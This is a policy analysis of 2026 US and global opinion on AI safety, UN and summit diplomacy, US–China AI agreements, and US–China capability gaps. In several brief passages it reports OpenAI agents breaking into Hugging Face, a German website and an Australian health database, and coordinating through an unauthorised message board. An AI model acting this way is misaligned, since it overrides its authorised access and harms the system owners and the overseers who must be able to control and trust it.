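More people support safety rules for AI than support any particular speed of development. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% against. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger regulation, had voters choose between pairs of policies. Mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78% to 14%, and also beat every other alternative. Nobody in either survey had to consider how strict the standards would be or who would write them, and the companies that signed the White House Accord could also say that they supported independent standards.

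### Opinion and salience

The salience of AI, meaning how much it matters to people compared with other issues, is low. Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in September that it ranked 22nd among voters' concerns. The ranking came from the pollster David Shor, who noted that AI was approximately tied with crime. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a survey of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last of 13 issues. The sponsor was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom AI industry groups had campaigned against. Such a group would have preferred to find that voters cared about AI, so the result is more credible than most commissioned polling.

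In July, a survey for the news publication Puck (2026) asked people to name the two most important issues facing the country. Two per cent put AI first and another 2% put it second. The combined 4% is about the same as for taxes and half the share for crime, but more than the 2% each for education and abortion. American politicians still lose seats over abortion. An issue that few people rank first can matter in politics if those who care will vote on it and the parties offer them a clear choice.

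Neither US party yet has a clear lead in public trust on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Trump's approval on AI was 31%. Democrats could try to exploit his low approval, but the public has little confidence in them on AI either.

Low salience probably gives a president more freedom in foreign policy. A president who signs or refuses an agreement with China to slow AI is unlikely to lose many votes directly over it. The Hugging Face intrusion did not hurt people, but an accident that did could change this quickly.

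### Would Americans slow down if China got ahead?

One September poll seems to show that voters reject Trump's argument about China. Hashim and colleagues report that 60% of the electorate wanted to slow AI "to make sure it is safe, even if that means China gets ahead".

The source for this figure names neither the pollster nor the sponsor, which is a real weakness because people are likely to repeat the figure. The question's wording also favours caution. It presents safety as the certain result of slowing down, though a slowdown might not achieve it, and it doesn't specify whether China could get ahead by a few months in chatbots or by several years in weapons. By contrast, Politico's poll from the same month found respondents split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

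Many people may not think the United States has a lead in AI to lose. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 36% of Americans thought China was already more advanced in AI than the United States, 12% thought the United States was ahead, 18% thought the two were equal and 33% were not sure. The phrase "even if China gets ahead" describes what the first group believes is already true, so their willingness to accept it is not evidence that they would give up an American lead.

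Other pollsters, with different sponsors, have found majorities for caution when China was in the question:

- Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that eight in ten voters told Fox News in December 2025 that they preferred careful development. Two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.
- Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found in April a majority for stricter rules even at the possible cost of America's lead.
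- Gallup found that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Most of the same public preferred to keep safety rules even if development slowed.
- TIME reported a similar preference in 2024, from an AI Policy Institute survey, among both Republicans and Democrats.

The polls point in the same direction too consistently for one sponsor's bias to explain the results. But "careful development" and "rules" are much milder than a slowdown, and Gallup's respondents wanted both safety and the lead in AI. No question specified how much of an advantage would be lost, so the polls cannot show how much Americans would give up for safety.

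Trump's voters disagree about whether to put AI safety ahead of competition with China. *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) describes a Politico poll in which 54% of Trump voters outside his MAGA movement put safe, well-regulated AI first even if China developed faster. Those inside the movement split 42% to 42%. An older survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling effort, suggests that the China argument can be persuasive. It asked the same people about AI policy before and after they had considered the threat of Chinese leadership in AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%, though half still preferred limits. The survey had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing about China, so some of the change may come from repeating the questions.

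A president who wanted an international agreement on AI would find the public much less united on that than on the need for rules. In May, Fox News (2026) asked voters whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently, and they divided 51% to 49%. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone.

### Opinion in other countries

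The best international surveys ask about AI in daily life rather than superintelligence. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries that spring. Across them, a median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 16% were more excited and 42% felt both equally. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%. In South Korea, which like the United States has a large technology industry, the figure was 16%.

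Awareness varied just as much. About half of adults in the United States, Germany, France and Japan had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. The averages for India and Kenya therefore include many people who were forming an opinion during the interview.

Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries with the accounting firm KPMG for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). In emerging economies 57% were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones. People in poorer countries may see more to gain, for example from a medical chatbot where there are few doctors. Part of the difference surely comes from the sample, since online surveys in those countries reach people who are richer, more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. In 2025 the polling company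 Ipsos found that across 30 countries 53% of people were nervous about products that use AI and 52% were excited about them, so many must have been both.

All three surveys predate the events of 2026. They give no reason to expect alarm in Delhi or Jakarta like that in Washington, and governments there probably face more public demand for access to AI than for a pause. According to *People around the world see a winner on AI*, people in 11 countries outside the United States, including allies such as France, Canada and Britain, see China as the leader in AI, a view of the race that differs from Trump's.

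Chinese respondents are among the most optimistic about AI anywhere. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese figure calls for caution, partly because Ipsos's online panel there is more urban and educated than the population. Foreign organisations must also work through licensed Chinese firms, and officials can refuse a questionnaire. Respondents may also hide their views. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) compares direct questions with list experiments, in which people report only how many statements on a list they agree with. A randomly chosen group gets a list with one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with it. Support for the Communist Party exceeded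 90% when researchers asked directly but was between 50% and 70% in the list experiments.

Talking about AI is less dangerous in China than talking about the Party, so survey answers about it are probably less distorted. But the state promotes AI as a source of national strength, and people who fear losing their jobs to it might hesitate to tell a stranger. Optimism about AI products is almost no help in judging whether Chinese people fear losing control of AI, or would accept slower development if the United States agreed to slow down too.

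### What experiments add

People who already believe an argument may differ from others in many ways, so it is hard to tell from a poll how much the argument itself affects their views. Survey experiments avoid this problem because researchers choose at random who reads which text. Any difference between the groups, beyond chance, then comes from the text.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from problems that AI already causes, such as bias and disinformation, as some researchers had argued. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, who were randomly assigned headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not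 reduce their worry about present harms, which was higher to begin with. Apparently, people can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another. The dangers may still compete for parliamentary time, which the experiments did not test. The experiments also measured answers soon after people read a few headlines, while a real campaign goes on for months and has opponents.

Experiments on treaties come mostly from climate and nuclear policy. Bechtel and Scheve (2013), in *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*, showed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States pairs of imaginary climate agreements. To estimate how each feature of an agreement affected support, they randomised six features separately: the cost to households, how countries divided the cost, how many countries took part, the share of world emissions those countries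 produced, the penalty for missing a target and who monitored compliance.

People preferred climate agreements that cost less, included more countries, divided the costs fairly and imposed a small sanction on countries that missed their targets. These preferences were much the same in all four countries, although the general level of support for climate action differed. If people judge an AI agreement in a similar way, a pact that includes China and penalises cheating should be easier to defend at home than a voluntary slowdown by American companies.

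Tingley and Tomz's *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014) seems to conflict with this. It used survey data from 26 countries and experiments in the United States to study whether people wanted their own country to cut fossil fuel use only if others did. The experiments varied what respondents heard about other countries' behaviour. Few people favoured strict tit for tat, in which a country pollutes because others do. Respondents were more willing to punish polluters with economic sanctions or public shaming, especially when the polluter was violating a treaty.

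Both results can be true, because a person may prefer an agreement with 160 members to one with 20 and still want their own country to act when others fail to. *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* (Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout, 2022) later found that people supported climate policies more when other countries also adopted them.

It is risky to apply the findings of climate experiments to AI. A country that cuts emissions alone still helps a little and has cleaner air, but one that slows its AI development alone may gain nothing if a rival builds the dangerous system anyway, and it may become weaker than that rival. Other countries' participation therefore probably matters more for AI than for climate, and the American division over China suggests this too. A randomised study could test it by varying whether China joins a pause and how inspectors would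 check compliance. Without such a study, the climate experiments are a reasonable guide to which treaty features matter, but a poor guide to how many people would support an AI treaty.

Governments can also change opinion about a treaty that is already popular. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted by the UN in 2017, bans the weapons outright, and every nuclear-armed state opposes it. In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022) randomised whether Americans read arguments like those their government makes against the treaty, or learned that particular groups opposed it. The treaty was popular with people who had read no criticism, but the official arguments reduced that support.

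American opinion on AI may be open to the same influence. Most people have thought little about international AI policy, Republicans are already divided over it, and Trump has told his supporters that a slowdown would help China. But if Trump met Xi and then praised a deal to limit dangerous AI, many of the Republicans who now want the US to act alone would probably reconsider.

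## The diplomatic record of the United Nations, the AI summits and US–China talks

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. They have agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about accidents. According to the American side, they have also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. These agreements are not treaties. The United Nations and a series of AI summits have produced far more documents, but no binding rule on superintelligence either.

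Diplomatic results differ in how much they require of a government. Talks require only that officials attend. An information channel requires them to share something they might have preferred to keep private. A political commitment is a promise about conduct that no court can enforce, while a binding rule is one a state has accepted as law. An information channel that governments use often can still do more good than a vague political commitment.

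### The summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China both signed its declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm from the most capable models and mentioned the problem of controlling them. No later summit text signed by both countries is as explicit about these risks.

| Summit | Signatories | United States | China | Language on extreme risk |
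|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | "Severe risks", including models that evade human oversight or copy themselves without permission |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | Did not sign | Signed | No comparable warning |
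| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Signed | Signed | A general call for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI |

The most demanding promise of the AI summits came from companies. In Seoul, 16 developers, including China's Zhipu, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Each company sets its own thresholds, and there is no penalty for breaking the promise.

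The French hosts of the Paris summit replaced "Safety" with "Action" in its name and gave more attention to jobs, energy use and access to AI. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit's declaration, for nearly opposite reasons that a count of signatures doesn't show. Vice President Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text was too vague on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

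The language on extreme risk weakened as the number of signatories grew. Surely one reason is that 80 governments can agree on less than 28 can. The hosts' priorities and the change of president in Washington also mattered, and four summits are too few to separate these causes. The New Delhi summit took place five months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, so its declaration doesn't show how governments would word one now.

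The summits' most lasting products have been sources of information. Governments at Bletchley Park commissioned the scientific survey that became Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*, and the network of national safety institutes grew out of a statement in Seoul. Both have continued, although enthusiasm for catastrophic language in the summit declarations has faded.

### The United Nations

The United States used to lead the UN's work on AI. It sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote in March 2024. That December, Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, chaired a Security Council meeting on AI. In Britain's statement, *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, the diplomat James Kariuki thanked him for American leadership on AI governance.

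Nine months later, in September 2025, the American position under Trump was very different. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, told the Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* covers that meeting and the General Assembly's debate the next day, which opened the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

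In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies that deal only with non-military AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together once a year, along with companies and researchers, to compare policies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They summarise research for governments but may not prescribe policy. In February 2026, 117 states voted to approve the Panel's first members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

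As the Assembly opened in September 2026, the Panel published an account of the Hugging Face intrusion, which described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. This gave governments with no frontier laboratory a source that neither OpenAI nor a rival state had written. But the Panel cannot compel companies to hand over records, so it will often depend on what they choose to reveal.

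That month, 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's General Debate mentioned AI. Only five delegations had raised it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The increase is huge, but it looks larger because the earlier debate took place in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few heads of government had any reason to mention AI. The count also includes any mention of AI, whatever the speaker's concern. The UN's own summary of the speeches lists control, accountability and equitable access as prominent themes, and a request for cheaper access to AI is not a call to slow it down. The figure is good evidence that AI has become a normal subject for heads of government, but very poor evidence of how many of them fear superintelligence.

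Days before the session, Secretary-General António Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

### The Security Council briefing of 23 September

The Council had discussed AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025, but this was its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the meeting. It argued that the subject belonged in a body that deals with war and peace because AI gives more people access to dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise. That argument is about misuse. Loss of control is harder to fit into the Council's usual work, because there may be no hostile state or armed group to name.

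French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot said that AI's capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, evaluate and control the risks. Taken literally, this would sometimes require developers to wait. Kratsios said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. He also said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This was slightly milder than his 2025 statement because he accepted dialogue. Shang and Tan report that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and equal attention to development and security.

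The Chinese position is easier to support than the French one because it requires less of anyone. A government can promise to balance development and security while developing AI as fast as it likes. China also benefits from presenting itself as the great power that wants shared rules, particularly to countries that resent American control of advanced chips. Chinese officials may be sincere, but they would probably give much the same speeches at the UN if they were not.

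Russia's delegate wanted any dialogue to be intergovernmental and to rest on consensus, which would give every participant a veto.

The experts and company heads made more concrete proposals than most of the diplomats. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting incidents. He also called for licensing of frontier AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and secure channels for sharing newly found vulnerabilities. According to Xinhua, Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and building systems that let states evaluate frontier models.

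All three wanted governments to share more information, and Altman and Amodei run companies that hold much of it. Chinese companies might have added a different view. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that day that DeepSeek and Moonshot were expected to brief the Council (Zhang, 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*), but neither is among the four invited speakers Shang and Tan name.

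The meeting was a briefing, so the Council did not vote. A binding resolution would have needed the consent of all five permanent members, and Kratsios had just made clear that the United States was unlikely to give it.

### Proposals from middle powers

An accident in a foreign company's frontier AI laboratory can reach a middle power before its government knows that the model exists. On the day the Council met, for example, Australia's prime minister announced that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a state database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation. OpenAI said that the model had entered non-public parts of the service during an internal exercise in June, and that the company had found no evidence of access to records tied to individual patients.

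In Britain's proposals to the Council, foreign secretary Ed Miliband said governments must make sure that AI is safe and AI companies are transparent, and must get better at guarding against accidents. Britain is better placed than most middle powers to do this because its own institute already tests frontier models. France wants a global mechanism within the UN. India used the New Delhi summit to press for wider access to AI and the computing power behind it, which is closer to what many poorer countries want. These proposals can conflict. Strict limits on who may have the most capable models would reduce some of the dangers that worry Britain but confirm India's fear of exclusion.

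Middle powers have made the most progress on military AI, in a separate series of summits started by the Netherlands and South Korea. In The Hague in 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible military use. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed text, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The hosts can convene governments, but they have nothing to offer the United States or China in return for signing.

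China is also courting many of the same governments. It formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at its annual AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026 (Asia Times, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) also describes Beijing as using open-source AI to win over the rest of the world. A country that runs Chinese models has a practical reason to support China's view of global rules, whatever its diplomats think about superintelligence.

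### The United States and China before September 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The commitment was political, had no provision for inspection, and probably did not require either country to change its plans. Later officials could still cite it as a statement on AI and weapons that both leaders had accepted.

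In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation and agreed to open talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), which cites Reuters. By 21 July officials were planning a session for September. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion the same day, so the public alarm that followed cannot explain why the two governments decided to talk, though it may have influenced what they talked about.

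The two governments described the Beijing summit differently. In *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the White House wrote of a relationship of strategic stability "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares the two sides' accounts and concludes that they meant different things by stability. The Americans promoted deals, while the Chinese promoted a doctrine. By September the Chinese version of the formula had become "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Chinese diplomats often use "respect" when they want Washington to stay out of what they consider internal affairs, so the addition was probably deliberate.

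### Washington in September, line by line

Bessent met Chinese officials in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit and proposed a system of alerts for serious AI incidents. Stanciuc reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. The Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), describes the exchange as part of consultations on economic and trade issues.

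Bessent is the treasury secretary, and his counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, handles economic policy. Talks on AI accidents can therefore get the attention of officials with direct access to both leaders, but a quarrel about tariffs could also interrupt the talks. In July 2024, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan.

According to Asia Times, some Chinese commentators attributed the American interest to fear that China was gaining the upper hand in AI. Trump's public remarks at the time offer little support for this. He said he did not want new guardrails because they might endanger America's lead.

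After the visit, each government published its own list of results. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, and Xinhua published the Chinese list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the next day. AI is the seventh of the eight Chinese items. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two lists' passages on AI together, and they differ slightly.

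| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | They "agreed to establish" one for "SI incidents" | They "agree to establish" one for "AI incidents" |
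| Agreement on the term "super intelligence" | Reported as a result | Absent from the list |

The two governments' sentences are so alike that negotiators must have worked from a common draft. The matching parts are the most reliable evidence of what the governments agreed, because both were willing to accept those words in public. The clearest difference is in the name. Chinese officials did not adopt "super intelligence" in their written text, even if Xi accepted the term in conversation.

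The difference between "by" and "in" November seems trivial, and both versions put the first session no later than that month. The verbs are more informative. The Americans treated the dialogue as already existing, presumably because of the talks in New York, but neither side described the incident channel as ready for use.

Neither passage limits training, sets a standard for testing models or mentions loss of control. The White House had not defined what would count as an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though the analysts it cites saw some value in working groups that might keep disputes from escalating. The two militaries separately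 agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

### How an incident alert would have to work

If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital network, someone at the company would have to notice, and the company would have to tell the US government. US officials would then have to judge the matter serious enough to report to Beijing, and Chinese officials would have to believe it was an accident. The September agreement covers only the conversation between the two governments. The first delay may well happen inside a company, since OpenAI officials knew for weeks that their agents had hacked a German website and did not disclose it.

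Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that the United States and China lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports this argument alongside a suggestion from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution that the two countries start by sharing limited technical information that gives away nothing sensitive. His approach is modest, but a channel is more likely to work in a crisis if officials have practised using it on minor matters.

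Bessent described a fuller agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) and a longer version, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary listed neither subject, so both are best read as American hopes for the dialogue until a Chinese official confirms them.

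### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met again on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, three days after Washington further tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control and for cooperation on safety. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) rightly presents these as contrasting approaches, but each man had been saying much the same in September.

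Bessent added a new element the next day, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that no major operation should start without human involvement. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, quotes these remarks.

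Bessent's phrases describe two different promises. If humans must be involved in any military decision, the rule applies to a drone that picks its own target and to a missile defence system that fires faster than a person can react. If the rule covers only the launch of major operations, it requires almost no change from either country today, because presidents and generals already make those decisions. "Involved" is also a loose term, because an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds counts as involved.

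Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. It is broader than the 2024 Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but less well supported. Both governments included the Lima statement in their accounts, whereas the source for this understanding is an interview with Bessent, an American official. Bessent combined it with a warning about "dangerous" Chinese models and an argument that American laboratories must keep their lead.

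BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), a report from Shenzhen, goes further, stating that the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for managing AI safety. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and neither government appears to have published the phrase. The article also says the leaders agreed to maintain the tariff truce, whereas Reuters reported that the truce still awaited a decision in December. "Minimum guardrails" may be a loose description of the military understanding, since Reuters also mentions "other safeguards" alongside human involvement. It should not count as a separate agreement unless either government confirms it.

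### What the two governments have committed themselves to

| Result | Kind | Condition in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi declarations | Political commitment | General wording; no penalties |
| Seoul promises by AI companies | Political commitment | Each company sets its own thresholds |
| UN Scientific Panel | Information channel | At work; cannot compel disclosure |
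| UN Global Dialogue | Talk | Annual |
| Security Council briefing | Talk | No vote |
| Lima understanding on nuclear weapons | Political commitment | In both governments' accounts; no verification |
| US–China AI dialogue | Talk | Agreed; no separate November session announced |
| US–China incident channel | Information channel | Agreed; no public staffing or threshold |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Political commitment | Known from Bessent's account; scope unclear |

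Nothing in this record is a binding rule. The closest thing elsewhere is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, so it would do little to restrain a military AI race.

Speeches and communiqués are weak evidence of intent because leaders risk little by making them. Xi can call for human control because he fears losing it, or because the phrase makes Trump look reckless, and nobody outside his circle can tell which from the words alone. A statement is more informative when it goes against the speaker's usual line. Trump has told voters that alarm about AI helps only China, yet his treasury secretary asked China for an alert system. This suggests that someone in the administration takes accidents seriously enough to risk looking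 inconsistent. It doesn't suggest that the administration would accept a limit on American development, which Kratsios rejected at the Security Council in the same week.

Better evidence would come from actions that are difficult or risky for the government taking them. China could use the channel to report an embarrassing failure in one of its own laboratories. The United States could name the people who will answer the calls and require companies to report to them quickly. Even a published definition of an incident would help, because each government could then hold the other to it.

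The promised dialogue is an early test, and the result so far is disappointing. As of 17 November, neither government had announced a date for a session separate from the Shenzhen summit, and by early December neither appears to have announced that one had taken place. Officials may have met quietly, or they may regard the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. In the latter case, the dialogue has so far added little to what the two presidents would have discussed anyway.

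Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expects them to deal with the unfinished tariff cuts and the truce. Neither government has announced an AI agenda for the meeting.

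## Measurements of which countries lead in AI

The United States has the best AI models and most of the computing power that trains and runs them. China's models trail by an uncertain margin, with published estimates ranging from two to nine months. China is much further behind on chips, but it generates over twice as much electricity as the United States. No other country is close on models, though the Netherlands, Taiwan and a few others control things that both leaders need.

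### The best models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model that led this index came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Europe was further back. Mistral Medium 3, a French model released in May 2025, scored 135, below the 139 that China's DeepSeek-R1 had reached in January.

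The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), estimated that China lagged by about eight months after testing DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It used a method from school exams, in which the probability that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of success, so on a task where DeepSeek's model had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten.

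On the benchmarks that DeepSeek published, the same model looked only two months behind. CAISI's figure is more credible, because CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and included some that developers could not have trained on. But CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, and outsiders cannot repeat the secret tests.

Other comparisons put the two countries almost level. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 found a gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. Stanford's percentage comes from Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Arena's ratings have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between them means little. At a rating near 1,500, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, and users would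 prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. The leader could still have a long lead on hard tasks, because most questions people ask a chatbot are easy for both models.

### How to compute a lead in months

Analysts can measure a lead in time by counting the days since the leader first reached the follower's best score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on an index of general ability, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown from 64 to 93 days because no open-weight model had scored higher.

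Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 368 by then, but the calculation does not include that score. The time Moonshot will need to gain the remaining 31 points is a forecast.

The analyst also has to choose which models to match. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that matching the follower's model to the leader's model that scores just above it makes the lag look short, while matching it to the one just below makes the lag look long. A third method, which CAISI uses, fits a smooth line to each country's scores and measures the distance between the lines.

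Errors in the scores also affect the estimated lag. In a table that Epoch AI published in May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed that level. If Kimi's true score were at the bottom of its 95% confidence interval, it would match GPT-5 instead, and the lag would be over eight months.

The estimates below differ partly because they compare different things. Barry's estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking skills.

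| Source | Model that is behind | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own benchmarks | The same | About 2 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 (Chinese, open-weight), hacking only | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | About 3 months |

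An average can hide a large gap in the skill that most worries a government. Raschka puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 only 95 days behind when its weights came out in July. But that month, the British and American testing institutes tested it on exploiting 41 real software flaws. It never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so on about 20 of the 41, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

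All these lags are based on public release dates. Companies finish models well before they release them, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, were unreleased. If American companies hold back their strongest models for longer than Chinese companies do, the published lag understates the real one. A Chinese company could also have a better model than outsiders know. Washington and Beijing may therefore be planning around different estimates of the gap.

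### Chips and electricity

The American lead is much larger in compute, the processing power that AI needs. Epoch AI estimated in October that the United States had acquired 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the compute, because it relies more on weaker chips. These figures come from a Taiwanese news report on the estimate, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Epoch worked mainly from customs records, which can miss smuggled chips and do not show who rents the chips.

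Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world AI computing capacity grows about 3.3 times a year. At that pace, a sevenfold gap equals about 20 months of growth, far more than any estimate of China's lag in models. The lag in models is probably smaller because Chinese engineers get more out of each chip and Chinese companies use foreign compute and copy American models.

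China's advantage is electricity. In 2024 it generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours, against roughly 4,400 in the United States, and it adds new power stations several times faster. But the International Energy Agency estimated that American data centres used 45% of the electricity consumed by data centres worldwide that year, compared with 25% for Chinese ones and 15% for European ones. American developers wait for grid connections, while Chinese developers have power but lack the best chips, so a power shortage would help China only if it could also get enough chips.

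### Use across the economy

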